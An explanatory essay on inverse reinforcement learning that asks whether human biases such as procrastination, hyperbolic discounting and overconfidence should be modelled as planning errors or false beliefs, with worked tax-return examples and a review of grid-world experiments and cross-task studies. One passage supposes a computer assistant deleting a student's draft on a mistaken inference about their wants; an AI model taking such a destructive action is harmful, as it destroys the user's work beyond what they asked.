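# Human biases as planning errors or as false beliefs: where to put overconfidence, discounting and misbeliefs in a model of a person

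## The parts of a model of a person, and the question of where a bias belongs

In machine learning, cognitive science and economics, a model of a person is a set of assumptions connecting what someone wants to what they do. Researchers can use such a model to estimate what someone wants from how they behave. Economists have done this since the 1980s, often to forecast how people would respond to a tax that no government has tried. Computer scientists took up the same problem around 2000, because nobody could write down exactly what a robot should aim for when it clears a table. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that they arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where developers used data from 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade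 off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

Many of the mistakes people make are systematic. For example, they underestimate how long work will take and put off things they mean to do. A modeller has to represent each of these mistakes as either a flaw in the person's reasoning or a false belief about the world, and the choice affects what the modeller concludes the person wants.

### From wants to choices

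Suppose a man's tax return is due tomorrow at midnight, and he will get a refund if he files it. Tonight he can start on the return or take the evening off. If he starts tonight, he will notice any missing document early enough to ask for it, and his chance of being able to finish tomorrow is 90 per cent. If he waits, the chance is 50 per cent.

The *reward function*, $r$, scores each outcome by how much he wants it, say 10 for finishing and getting the refund, 2 for an evening off and 0 for an evening of paperwork. The *true dynamics*, $T$, are the actual probabilities of what follows each action in each situation, here the 90 and the 50 per cent. His *world model*, $\hat{T}$, is what he believes those probabilities to be, right or wrong. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, is a number below one that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 tomorrow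 counts for 9 tonight.

The Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, combines these parts into a value $Q$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is a situation that could come next, and $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of that situation. The maximum is the value of the best action available to him in $s'$, so using it means assuming that he will choose well later. The sum averages these later values, weighted by their probabilities, and $\gamma$ discounts the average because it lies one step in the future.

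We solve the equation backwards, starting with tomorrow. If he can submit the return then, finishing it (10) is better than an evening off (2), so that situation is worth 10. If a document is missing, he may as well rest, and the situation is worth 2. Starting tonight is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) = 8.28, and waiting is worth 2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 7.40, so he should start tonight.

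The result is a *policy*, $\pi$: a full pattern of behaviour that specifies the action, or the chance of each action, in every situation. His is to start tonight, and tomorrow to finish if he can and rest if he can't. The *planner*, $D$, is whatever procedure turns a reward function and a picture of the world into a policy, so that

$$\pi = D(\hat{T}, r)$$

An ideal planner solves the Bellman equation exactly. A real person may look only one evening ahead. Such a systematic fault is a *planning error*, and it would remain even if all his beliefs were correct. A *misbelief* is an error in $\hat{T}$. Suppose he thinks that waiting leaves him an 80 per cent chance of finishing. Waiting then appears to be worth 9.56, so he takes the evening off, even though his reasoning is sound.

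### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The modeller can't directly observe any of the three terms on the right-hand side of the formula above, so the usual approach is to fix two by assumption and solve for the third. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes the standard method as assuming that behaviour is optimal for the true dynamics, apart from some noise in the decisions. This amounts to setting $\hat{T} = T$ and making the planner ideal except for the noise.

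Economists call the assumption about beliefs *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust consider it a strong assumption. They point out that newer methods that never estimate the probabilities still rely on it, because they treat the transitions in the data as the ones people expected. When the assumption is false, a modeller can misread what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on modellers' false assumptions about people, imagine someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. A modeller who assumes that the walker knew the opening hours has to find another reason for the trip, such as a fondness for walks.

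The assumption about noise goes by the name of *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

$$P(a|s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity the person always takes the best action (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). For the man with the tax return, whose two options differ by 0.88, $\beta = 1$ gives a 71 per cent chance that he starts tonight, and $\beta = 5$ gives 99 per cent. In this model, small errors are common and large ones are rare. Noise of this kind is still the default. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (November 2026) describes the standard assumption as noisy, near-optimal planning over the full horizon, meaning that the person looks all the way to the end of the task.

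In a 2020 conversation with Rohin Shah, who had worked on this problem as a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Filan, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, suggested that the variety of human biases might be an argument for noisy rationality, since it commits the modeller to so little. Shah mostly agreed. A usable model has to give every action a decent probability and give better actions a higher one, and noisy rationality does both. But to err in exactly the proportions it predicts, a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises this as an objection to using it to model people with limited powers of reasoning.

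### Why random error cannot stand for a systematic mistake

Suppose the man puts off his return every year for ten years, and regrets it every year. With the rewards given above and $\beta = 1$, he has a 29 per cent chance of waiting in any one year, so the probability of ten delays in a row is about five in a million. Even at the noisiest setting, where he chooses by coin toss, the probability is only about one in a thousand. If the modeller instead changes the reward function so that an evening off is worth 4, waiting becomes the better choice, and the probability of ten delays in a row rises to 23 per cent. Any procedure that looks for the reward function under which the data are most probable will therefore assign a high value to his evenings off, when in fact he wanted the refund and kept misjudging the paperwork.

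Shah made the same point to Filan with a coin analogy. Even if a modeller who assumed noisy rationality somehow had the right reward function, they would have to explain a regular mistake by saying that the person flips a coin each time and it always comes up tails. Because that is so implausible, the modeller instead infers that the mistake was something the person wanted.

A modeller who knows a person's rewards and keeps them fixed can still predict that person's behaviour badly. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter with three routes to work, of which B is the best. For four days the commuter takes route A. Noisy rationality still gives B a high probability on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person has settled on a whole policy, with better policies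 more likely than worse ones, and they update their estimate of that policy as they observe what the person does. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, this method predicted real players about as well as a model trained on much more human data. They mention biases, muscle memory and limited computation as possible reasons why people are consistent, and their method works the same way for each.

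That may be enough for prediction, but not for learning what people want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates this with a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model could correctly predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

Steinhardt and Evans ran an inference of this sort on a simulated procrastinator called Alice. She has nine days to write a paper, each day she works or relaxes, and she leaves the work until the last possible day. A fully rational Alice would write the paper on day one or never, since she gains nothing by waiting. Under the assumption that she chooses optimally apart from some noise, six days of relaxing made it nearly certain that she did not care about the paper. When she then wrote it, the estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting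 value, because the only explanation left was that her behaviour was very noisy. A second version of the inference allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never reached the confident wrong conclusion. The comparison favours the second version because procrastination is the behaviour it allows for, so it shows the harm in leaving out the right bias but not how to find out which bias is right.

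### The student and the deadline

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of that harder problem. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The question is what the student wanted.

One reading is that the forecast was false. The student wanted to submit on time and planned sensibly for a two-week job, but the job needed more than four weeks. Shah and colleagues read the story this way, as a case of the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. A student like this needs a better estimate and would act on it.

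Alternatively, the estimate may have been fair, but the student never put in the two weeks because each day offered something more pleasant to do. The usual model for this is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which rewards lose value quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. In one simple version, the value of a reward $d$ days away is divided by $1 + d$. A person who discounts this way prefers 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow, which is worth only 55 to them now. If both payments are moved thirty days into the future, the person prefers the larger one, which is now worth 3.44 against 3.23 for the smaller, but switches back when the thirtieth day arrives. In the same way, the student wants to finish the paper while the work is some way off, then avoids it when the day comes. A more accurate forecast would do little to help, but an earlier deadline or a locked phone might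 work.

The last reading is that the student likes writing late at night and doesn't much mind about the deadline. In that case the student is making no mistake, and a helpful assistant would leave them alone. A modeller can reach this reading from a reasonable assumption, even though it sounds far-fetched. Shah and colleagues warn that a modeller who assumes hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys the long nights, since someone who puts so much weight on the present keeps choosing them. A computer assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

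Noisy rationality includes only random errors, so it cannot represent the direction of the student's error. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

The tax return example has the same three readings, which we can quantify with the Bellman equation. Each row after the first changes one part of the model, and that change is enough to make the man wait.

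| What has changed | Value of starting tonight | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.28 | 7.40 |
| He believes that waiting leaves an 80 per cent chance | 8.28 | 9.56 |
| His discount factor is 0.5 | 4.60 | 5.00 |
| An evening off is worth 4 to him | 8.46 | 10.30 |

The row with the lower discount factor has two possible explanations, and the number in the equation is the same under both. He may care less about tomorrow, in which case 0.5 belongs to his wants. Or he may show *myopia*, which means giving later rewards less weight than one's own goals warrant, or not looking that far ahead. In that case, he would agree on reflection that the refund deserves more weight than he gave it.

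Ordinary people make this kind of judgement all the time, and what they know about a person's beliefs seems to affect how they explain his actions. Evans and colleagues showed people the path of a walker who heads for a vegetarian cafe but passes a donut shop and goes in, although another branch of the same donut chain was closer to where he set out. Discounting can explain the detour if the walker is *naive*, meaning that he does not foresee how his preferences will change as he gets near the donuts. (A *sophisticated* walker foresees this and takes a longer way round.) Some participants knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and had twice seen signs that he preferred the cafe. They rated temptation as the best explanation. Another 31 participants saw the same path but knew neither of these things, and wrote explanations in their own words. They more often suggested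 a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer branch was open, or a plain preference for the second branch. The comparison is loose, because the groups also differed in their tasks and in their evidence about the walker's preferences.

### Filan's question

Anyone who infers what people want from their behaviour therefore has to estimate or assume how often bad choices come from bad planning and how often from bad information. Rawat and Rust (August 2026) found relatively little work on whether people's poor choices reflect an inability to optimise or irrational beliefs.

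In their 2020 conversation, Filan asked Shah why he and his colleagues had put all biases into the planner, which they gave the true environment to work with and then tried to learn from simulated behaviour. Filan found the choice odd because much of what he would call human bias, including much of what fills popular books on the subject, consists of drawing wrong inferences or "having a bad idea of what's going on in the world".

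Shah gave two answers. The first was practical: this was the version he had some idea how to handle. The second was that the planner can take in false beliefs too. One can think of a person with a bad picture of the world as having a planner that receives the true picture, turns it into a bad one, and then plans with the bad one. In symbols, if $D^*$ is an ideal planner and $g$ is the distortion, the person's planner is

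$$D(T, r) = D^*(g(T), r)$$

This works in principle, and it makes a misbelief seem like another kind of planning error. For example, the simulated overconfident agent in the 2019 paper plans by an ordinary optimal method, but with altered probabilities for the outcomes of its moves.

Filan objected that the typical human bias is poorly modelled by supposing that the brain contains an exact model of how everything works. Shah agreed, then corrected his account of the paper. He recalled that the true dynamics were the same in all of the environments, and that the neural network serving as the planner was free to learn a warped version of them. So the researchers' model of the human planner had one incorrect picture of the world built into it, rather than having learned to take in correct dynamics and distort them.

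The correction matters because the two arrangements imply different beliefs once the world changes. Take a walker on icy ground who slips on one step in five but expects to slip on one in ten. If the walker has a distortion $g$ that halves every risk, then on ground where people slip on two steps in five, the walker will expect to slip on one in five. If the walker instead has a fixed false belief, the expected risk will stay at one in ten everywhere. Shah remembered the paper's environments as all sharing the same risk of slipping, and in such environments no amount of behaviour would be enough to tell which of the two the walker has. Filan had in mind something closer to how people form beliefs from what they see and what others tell them, which neither arrangement describes.

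This exchange is hard to follow partly because "world model" is used in two senses. Shah and colleagues use it for the true environment without its rewards: the situations, the available actions, the actual probabilities and the length of the task. Shah used it that way when he explained the planner to Filan. When Filan remarked that the paper assumes an accurate world model, he meant the beliefs in the person's head, since the true environment cannot be inaccurate. From here on, "world model" means the person's beliefs.

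## The case for putting biases in the planner

Shah told Filan that putting every bias in the planner was the version he knew how to handle. A better argument for it than convenience is that a planner is a procedure, and people may use the same procedure for different tasks. If the man with the tax return waits because he gives tomorrow half the weight he should, we would expect him also to put off the dentist, leave the washing-up and save too little for his old age. A modeller who has measured the fault on tax returns can correct for it in all three. If he instead waits because he overrates his chance of finishing, the modeller has learned about his view of paperwork but not his view of dentists, and has to search a great many beliefs to find each false one separately.

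Putting biases in the planner is useful only if a modeller can learn the faulty procedure from behaviour and a person uses the same procedure from task to task. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the procedure in 2019, but they assumed that it stays the same across tasks.

### Learning a planner from behaviour

In Shah and colleagues' set-up, the planner receives the true environment and a reward function and returns a policy. The modeller sees the environment and the policy and has to find the reward function. This requires assumptions, because if the planner can be any function, no amount of data will identify the reward function. A planner that ignores its inputs and always returns the observed policy is compatible with every reward function.

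Shah and colleagues' main assumption is that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, so the modeller can learn one planner from many tasks. With this assumption alone, the modeller still can't tell what the person wants, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. The modeller could conclude that people want to avoid everything they work for and are extremely bad at planning to avoid it. Shah and colleagues try to rule this out by assuming either that the person is close to optimal or that the modeller already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

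Outside a simulation, it is hard to know what someone wants, even in a few tasks. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, consider asking people for pairs of behaviours and reward functions. The experimenters would need some way to check the reward functions, and any mistakes they made about which biases affect people's choices and reports would remain.

### Five simulated people on a grid

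The test environments are 14-by-14 grids with walls. Seven squares carry a reward, which may be negative. A simulated person can step in any of four directions or stay put, but any step may send the person sideways instead.

Two of the five biased people discount hyperbolically. The naive discounter heads for a large reward, passes close to a small one and stops there. The sophisticated discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous path around the small reward. The myopic person plans only a few steps ahead, goes straight to whatever reward is near and never finds out that there is a bigger one. The overconfident person overestimates the probability of each step's most likely result, so they underrate the risk of slipping into a penalty area and take the shortest path past it. The underconfident person underestimates that probability and takes a long detour around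 penalties they would probably never have hit. Shah and colleagues added an optimal person for comparison and a noisy version of each of the six, for twelve in total.

All twelve plan by some form of *value iteration*, a standard way of solving the Bellman equation. It gives every square a starting value of zero, applies the equation to every square, and then repeats this with the new values, so each round accounts for one more future step. The researchers produced the biases by altering this calculation. For the overconfident and underconfident people, they altered only the probabilities.

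To learn a planner, they used a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers approximate these rounds. On a grid, a square's new value depends only on nearby squares, and the rule is the same everywhere. The network can therefore calculate it by sliding one small set of weights across the map and taking the maximum over the actions. Exact value iteration would take those weights from the true probabilities, but here training adjusts them until the network's policy matches the person's. The learned weights therefore combine how the person plans with what the person believes about slipping.

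A modeller can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network's weights to find the planner, or hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards to find out what the person wants. In both cases, they try to make the network's policy match the one they observed.

Shah and colleagues built one method on each of their alternative assumptions. The known-rewards method learns the planner from 7,000 policies in tasks where the modeller knows the rewards, then infers the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. The near-optimal method is given 8,000 policies but no rewards. It first trains the network on 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal planner and makes an initial guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusts the weights and the rewards together. The method uses the assumption that the person is nearly optimal only to set the initial weights and rewards.

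They compared both methods with networks that had been trained to imitate either an optimal or a noisily rational planner and then kept fixed. They scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring the true reward obtained, as a percentage of the maximum.

### What learning the bias gained, and what the network lost

The table averages their results over the six people without noise, the six with noise, and all twelve. The last row is from an additional test in which they replaced the network with value iteration itself, using a smooth approximation to the maximum.

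| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Known-rewards method | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Near-optimal method | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner with no bias | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. Assuming that the person plans optimally works well unless their choices are noisy, when it does terribly because the modeller has to treat every random step as something the person wanted. The learned planners usually did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, without the modeller having to know in advance which was better.

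The results in the column without noise are much less encouraging. The exact planner contains no bias, so it misdescribes five of those six people, but it still earned 95.8 per cent. The known-rewards method earned 86.6 per cent, the same as a network based on the assumption that there were no biases to learn. So for these people, learning the biases did not help, and using a network instead of the exact planner lowered earnings by about nine percentage points. For the optimal person alone, the exact planner earned 98.1 per cent and the known-rewards method 86.9. The near-optimal method earned 86.2 per cent according to the paper's text and 88.5 per cent according to its appendix.

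There was little to gain because most of these biases barely interfere with the inference. Shah and colleagues suspect that someone who eventually reaches the best square, by whatever route, has shown the modeller where it is, and the modeller then only has to go there and stay to score well. The myopic person may never reach the best square, and for that bias the exact planner's score drops to 87.5 per cent.

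There was more to lose because the network plans imperfectly even after thousands of examples, possibly because it has only ten rounds. In each round a reward affects only the values of nearby squares, so ten may be too few when the route around the walls is long. The modeller then adjusts the rewards until the network's policy matches the person's, so the network's mistakes distort the inferred rewards. Planning mistakes also distorted the rewards inferred for the man who put off his tax return every year, but here the mistakes are the modeller's rather than the person's.

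Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is "dwarfed" by the loss from approximate planning. This holds for the people without noise, but with noisy people the exact planner did badly, and learning the bias sometimes helped a lot. For the noisy naive discounter, the known-rewards method earned 98.5 per cent, while the network that assumed noisy rationality earned 77.3 per cent.

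The size of the gain also depended on the bias. With hyperbolic discounters, noisy or not, the known-rewards method beat the better fixed assumption by 4 to 24 points. With the overconfident and underconfident people, whose only systematic fault is a false belief about slipping, it never beat the better assumption. The experiment was a poor test of whether the network could learn overconfidence, because an exact planner that ignored the bias already earned 97.5 per cent when there was no noise. The difference is therefore weak evidence that networks of this kind learn planning errors more easily than misbeliefs.

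Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the person's steps on new grids, with the same rewards but the walls moved. The best predictor was a version of the near-optimal method that skipped the training on optimal policies. It predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal person's steps, against 63.6 for the full method. Yet planning with the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward. This figure was the same for all twelve people, which suggests that the inferred rewards contained no information about any of them. Presumably everything the network learned about people was stored in the planner. The exact planner predicted only 25.7 per cent of the optimal person's steps, but the rewards inferred with it earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum. A flexible planner can thus account for nearly everything a person does, even when the inferred reward function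 is uninformative. In this experiment, assuming that people are nearly optimal, or knowing some of their rewards, prevented that.

Later work suggests that the network was the problem and that the behaviour itself contained enough information. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the experiment with a method that learns no planner. They trained a network on pairs of policies and known rewards to infer rewards directly from a policy. The method came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person and always did at least as well as the known-rewards method. They conjecture that it did better because it avoids a bottleneck in the older method, which has to approximate the person's planner first and then solve a second problem through that approximation.

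This helps anyone who wants to learn about biases from data, but it gives up much of what made the planner attractive. The method of Schwarzer and colleagues only works if the behaviour comes from the same source in training and in use. It also needs tasks with known rewards. They trained it on 5,000 for the grids, but it still did fairly well with 80 on a simple task in which a robot arm reaches for a target. The method also contains no separate description of how the person goes wrong that a modeller could use to predict what the person will do in a new kind of task.

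### Each bias as an edit to the Bellman equation

Modellers can also write the biases down. Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation in the form that value iteration uses:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big)$$

Here $V_i(s)$ is the value of situation $s$ after $i$ rounds. Each bias changes one part of the equation, and a single number sets its strength. In the table, $T$ is short for $T(s'|s,a)$, and the sum is over every possible next situation $s'$.

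| Bias | Edit | No bias when |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Replace $T$ with $T^n / \sum T^n$ | $n = 1$ |
| Optimism or pessimism | Replace $T$ with a probability proportional to $T e^{\omega (r + \gamma V_i)}$ | $\omega = 0$ |
| Myopic discounting | Lower $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ keeps its proper value |
| Short horizon | Stop after $h$ rounds | $h$ is very large |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Replace $r + \gamma V_i$ with $(r + V_i)/(1 + kV_i)$ | $k = 0$, which means no discounting |

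In this catalogue, noise is a change to the maximum and loss aversion is a change to the reward. Someone who judges a stretch of time only by its best moment has a different rule for combining present reward with future value. The catalogue therefore covers nearly every part of the equation. It also gives people who favour putting biases in the planner a short list of numbers to measure in one task and test in another, which a trained network does not.

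The formulas don't always do what their names suggest. With $n = 2$, the man with the tax return believes he has a 98.8 per cent chance of finishing if he starts tonight, when the true chance is 90. His 50 per cent chance if he waits doesn't change, because squaring two equal probabilities leaves them equal. Starting tonight then seems worth 8.91 and waiting still seems worth 7.40, so the illusion of control makes him *more* punctual. The formula exaggerates the probability of the most likely outcome, even when that outcome is failure. If people slip on three steps in five on some stretch of ground, a walker there would expect to slip on 69 per cent of them. The formula therefore describes overconfidence only where success is the most likely outcome.

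Optimism does make the man wait. With $\omega = 0.2$, he believes he would still have an 81 per cent chance of finishing if he waited, and waiting seems worth 9.62, compared with 8.82 for starting.

Myopic discounting and a short horizon both neglect the future, but they respond differently to the size of a future reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the man puts off the paperwork when the refund is worth 10 to him, but he would start tonight if it were worth more than 12. With a horizon of one round, he compares 2 for an evening off with 0 for paperwork, so no refund would be large enough to get him to start.

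The formula for hyperbolic discounting has the right curve but misses something that people do. Suppose the only reward is $R$, and it lies some days away. One day beforehand, the formula makes it worth $R/(1 + kR)$. Applying it again gives $R/(1 + 2kR)$, and $d$ days beforehand the reward is worth

$$\frac{R}{1 + dkR}$$

This falls steeply at first and then more slowly, as it should. With $k = 0.01$, 100 dollars in thirty days is worth 3.23, the same as in the student example. But 110 dollars in thirty-one days is worth 3.13 instead of 3.44, so this person prefers the smaller payment even when both are a month away. They never change their mind, because each round calculates today's values from tomorrow's by one fixed rule, and for a single delayed reward that rule preserves the order of preference. A planner must track each reward's delay as well as its value to reverse its preferences,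 as the naive discounter on the grid does.

Chan and colleagues used the catalogue to simulate biased people and found that wrongly assuming they are noisily rational can be worse than drawing no inference.

### False beliefs inside the planner

Illusion of control and optimism change only the transition probabilities in a person's calculation, so someone with either bias plans correctly from a false picture of the world. Chan and colleagues put these biases in the planner because their planner takes only the reward function as input and has the environment built in, which leaves no separate place for beliefs. They and Shah and colleagues use "planner" to mean everything that happens between wanting and acting. With a definition that broad, biases belong in the planner automatically, and we can't tell from the claim whether someone reasons badly or is misinformed.

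Optimism gives the planner's defenders a better reply. In the formula, the man's belief depends on how much he wants the refund. If the refund is worth 10 to him, he thinks that waiting leaves an 81 per cent chance of finishing. If it is worth 4, he thinks the chance is 59 per cent, although the paperwork and the true chance are the same. A world model that contains only probabilities can't express this dependence on reward, because it would have to hold different probabilities for the same event, but a planner can, because it receives the reward function along with the environment. The strength of the optimism, $\omega$, stays constant from task to task, while the beliefs it produces vary. If people's false beliefs mostly come from rules like this one, it makes sense to treat the rule as part of how they plan.

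But many false beliefs don't come from such a rule. Someone who walks to a closed cafe may have read the wrong opening hours, and no setting of $n$ or $\omega$ would let a modeller predict which cafe that person will be wrong about.

### Whether people plan alike across tasks

Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people have the same bias in many tasks. They find it reasonable for variations of a single task, but expect biases to differ between tasks because people may use rules of thumb specific to each. The weaker assumption was enough for their simulations, since every grid was of the same kind, but the argument about the dentist and the pension depends on people having the same bias in very different tasks.

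Cunningham, Bavelier and Green (2025), in *Rethinking planning metrics*, gave the same people three common planning tasks to see whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. In the Tower of London, people rearrange pieces on pegs to match a pattern; in the Zoo Map test, they plan a visit that obeys a set of rules; and in the Traveling Salesperson Problems, they look for a short route through a set of points. Correlations between the tasks were negligible and differed between the original sample and a preregistered replication. Scores on a planning task often correlated more strongly with scores on tasks that involve no planning than with scores on the other planning tasks.

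Planning scores agree more when the tasks resemble one another. In *Evaluating planning through play*, Cunningham, Bavelier and Green (2025) had 67 students from the same research play four small commercial video games that require thinking several steps ahead. Scores on these games agreed with one another better than scores on the standard tasks had. The games shared features, such as how many steps towards the goal a player could see, so this result fits the modest version of the assumption. *The Cognitive Components of Complex Planning* reports a similar mixture from 476 people who did nine tasks online. Skill at the board game Four-in-a-Row correlated with skill at all the other tasks, including two simpler planning tasks. But the analysis also found distinct factors behind planning in small and large sets of possible situations, with working memory mattering most in the large ones.

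None of these studies tests the assumption directly, because they compare how well people perform, and someone could make the same mistake in two tasks while scoring high on one and low on the other. Weak correlations can also come from poor measurement. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, with data from 579,114 respondents, and estimated the reliability of behavioural tasks at 0.25, against about 0.6 for self-reports. Two tasks with a reliability of 0.25 would correlate at only 0.25 even if they measured the same trait. Planning tasks may be more reliable than that, but a study of 67 people could easily miss a correlation of 0.25.

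A closer test is to fit a model to each person in several tasks and see whether the fitted numbers agree. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, did this with 291 people aged 8 to 30 and three learning tasks. They estimated the learning rate after a good outcome, which is how far a single result moves a person's estimate. Its average was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third, and a person's rate in one task did not predict their rate in another. The noise in people's choices did carry over in part, though less than it could have if it came from one fixed trait. This gives some support to putting biases in the planner, because noise in choosing belongs to the planner, whereas a learning rate describes how people form beliefs.

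Research on risk is less favourable to them. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* describes experiments with about 1,500 people, in which researchers fitted each person's loss aversion, their weighting of probabilities and how quickly extra money lost its appeal. The fitted values agreed between tasks no better than the raw behaviour did. Loss aversion is one of the biases in Chan and colleagues' catalogue, so here researchers measured a planner's fault in one task and mostly failed to find it in another.

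There may still be a general trait that single tasks measure badly. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that one general factor across 39 measures captured 61 per cent of the variance that its statistical model explained. Among 109 people tested again after six months, this factor had a reliability of 0.85. But it draws on attitudes as well as behaviour, and a modeller who only observes behaviour would lack most of that information. For planning itself, a doctoral dissertation by Felso estimates how burdensome each person finds it to look further ahead. In an experiment that manipulated this burden, the estimate was reliable for around 70 per cent of people. A feature of someone's planner can therefore be measured, but this doesn't show whether the estimate would hold in a different task.

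On this evidence, a modeller can reasonably reuse a planner across closely similar tasks, and can perhaps apply an estimate of someone's noisiness more widely. A modeller who has watched the man put off ten tax returns can expect him to put off the eleventh. But they would have to watch how he handles dentist appointments too before correcting for the same fault there, and they would then lose much of the advantage over learning his beliefs one at a time.

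## The case for putting biases in the world model

A false belief about one part of the world affects every goal a person pursues there. A driver who thinks that tyres grip on ice as well as on dry asphalt will brake too late on icy roads, whether going to work, the shops or the airport. A modeller who infers this belief from trips with a known destination can then use it to infer the driver's destination on other trips. Because beliefs can be reused across goals in this way, learning them one at a time is more efficient than it might seem.

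Braking late on ice would be sensible if the road behaved as the driver imagines. A modeller who knows what the driver believes about the road can still assume that the driver plans well and use the standard methods for inferring rewards, changing only the true dynamics $T$ to the believed dynamics $\hat{T}$. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm and tried it on people playing a video game.

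### Why people's models of the world are inexact

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that the world is too complicated for a brain to model exactly. Someone who had never seen a convertible would be puzzled by one, because it looks like a car with an essential part missing. Even our own limbs are too complex to model perfectly, so the brain has to plan movements with an approximate model of how an arm responds. An exact model might not be worth having anyway. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2014), in *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation*, point out that the best model balances accuracy against complexity. A model that fits every detail of the past will include accidents as if they were patterns.

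Beck and colleagues also show that a wrong model can produce errors that look random. Suppose a politician hires two polling companies to measure her approval rating every week. One asks 900 people and the other asks 100, but she assumes they ask equal numbers and takes the plain average of their results. If her true approval stays at 60 per cent, her estimate will typically be off by about 2.6 percentage points. If she gave the larger poll nine times the weight, it would be off by about 1.5. Her arithmetic contains no noise, so the extra error comes entirely from her false assumption, but someone watching her estimates vary from week to week could easily blame carelessness. A modeller who assumes noisy rationality would similarly lower $\beta$ to account for a mistake that has a definite cause.

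The argument from "suboptimal inference" only partly supports putting biases in the world model, because the term covers approximate calculation as well as false assumptions. One example is smell. Odours combine by a simple rule, but working out exactly which odours are present would take time that grows exponentially with the number of possible odours. Even someone who knew the rule perfectly would have to approximate. Any resulting error would come from the person's procedure, which makes it more like a planning error than a misbelief.

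### Recovering a belief from actions

A modeller who watches someone drive on ice sees the situation, the driver's action and what happens next. Ordinary methods of learning dynamics fit a model to what happens next. But the driver's belief concerns what they expected to happen, which the modeller can't see and which may never have occurred. Reddy and colleagues try to infer that belief from the driver's choices.

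They assume noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, but calculate the value of each action as a *soft Q-value*:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s'|s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

The upper equation is the Bellman equation with the person's beliefs in place of the true dynamics and the soft value $V$ in place of the maximum. The soft value is close to the maximum when one option is much better than the rest, and somewhat higher when several are good. It is 10.0003 for options worth 10 and 2, and 10.69 for two options worth 10 each.

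Instead of assuming the dynamics and solving for the rewards, Reddy and colleagues take tasks in which they already know the rewards and solve for $\hat{T}$. Each task $i$ has its own reward function $r_i$ and therefore its own values $Q_i$, but the same beliefs have to serve for all of the tasks. To connect the values to the beliefs, they define an error

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s'|s,a)\,\big(r_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big)$$

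and require it to be zero for every situation and action. When it is, $Q_i$ contains exactly the values that a person with beliefs $\hat{T}$ and wants $r_i$ would give to each action. Without this constraint, the algorithm could choose any values that matched the person's actions, and the result would reveal nothing about beliefs.

The algorithm then looks for the values and beliefs that make the observed actions most probable while satisfying the constraint. In practice, it satisfies the constraint only approximately, by minimising

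$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a|s) + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

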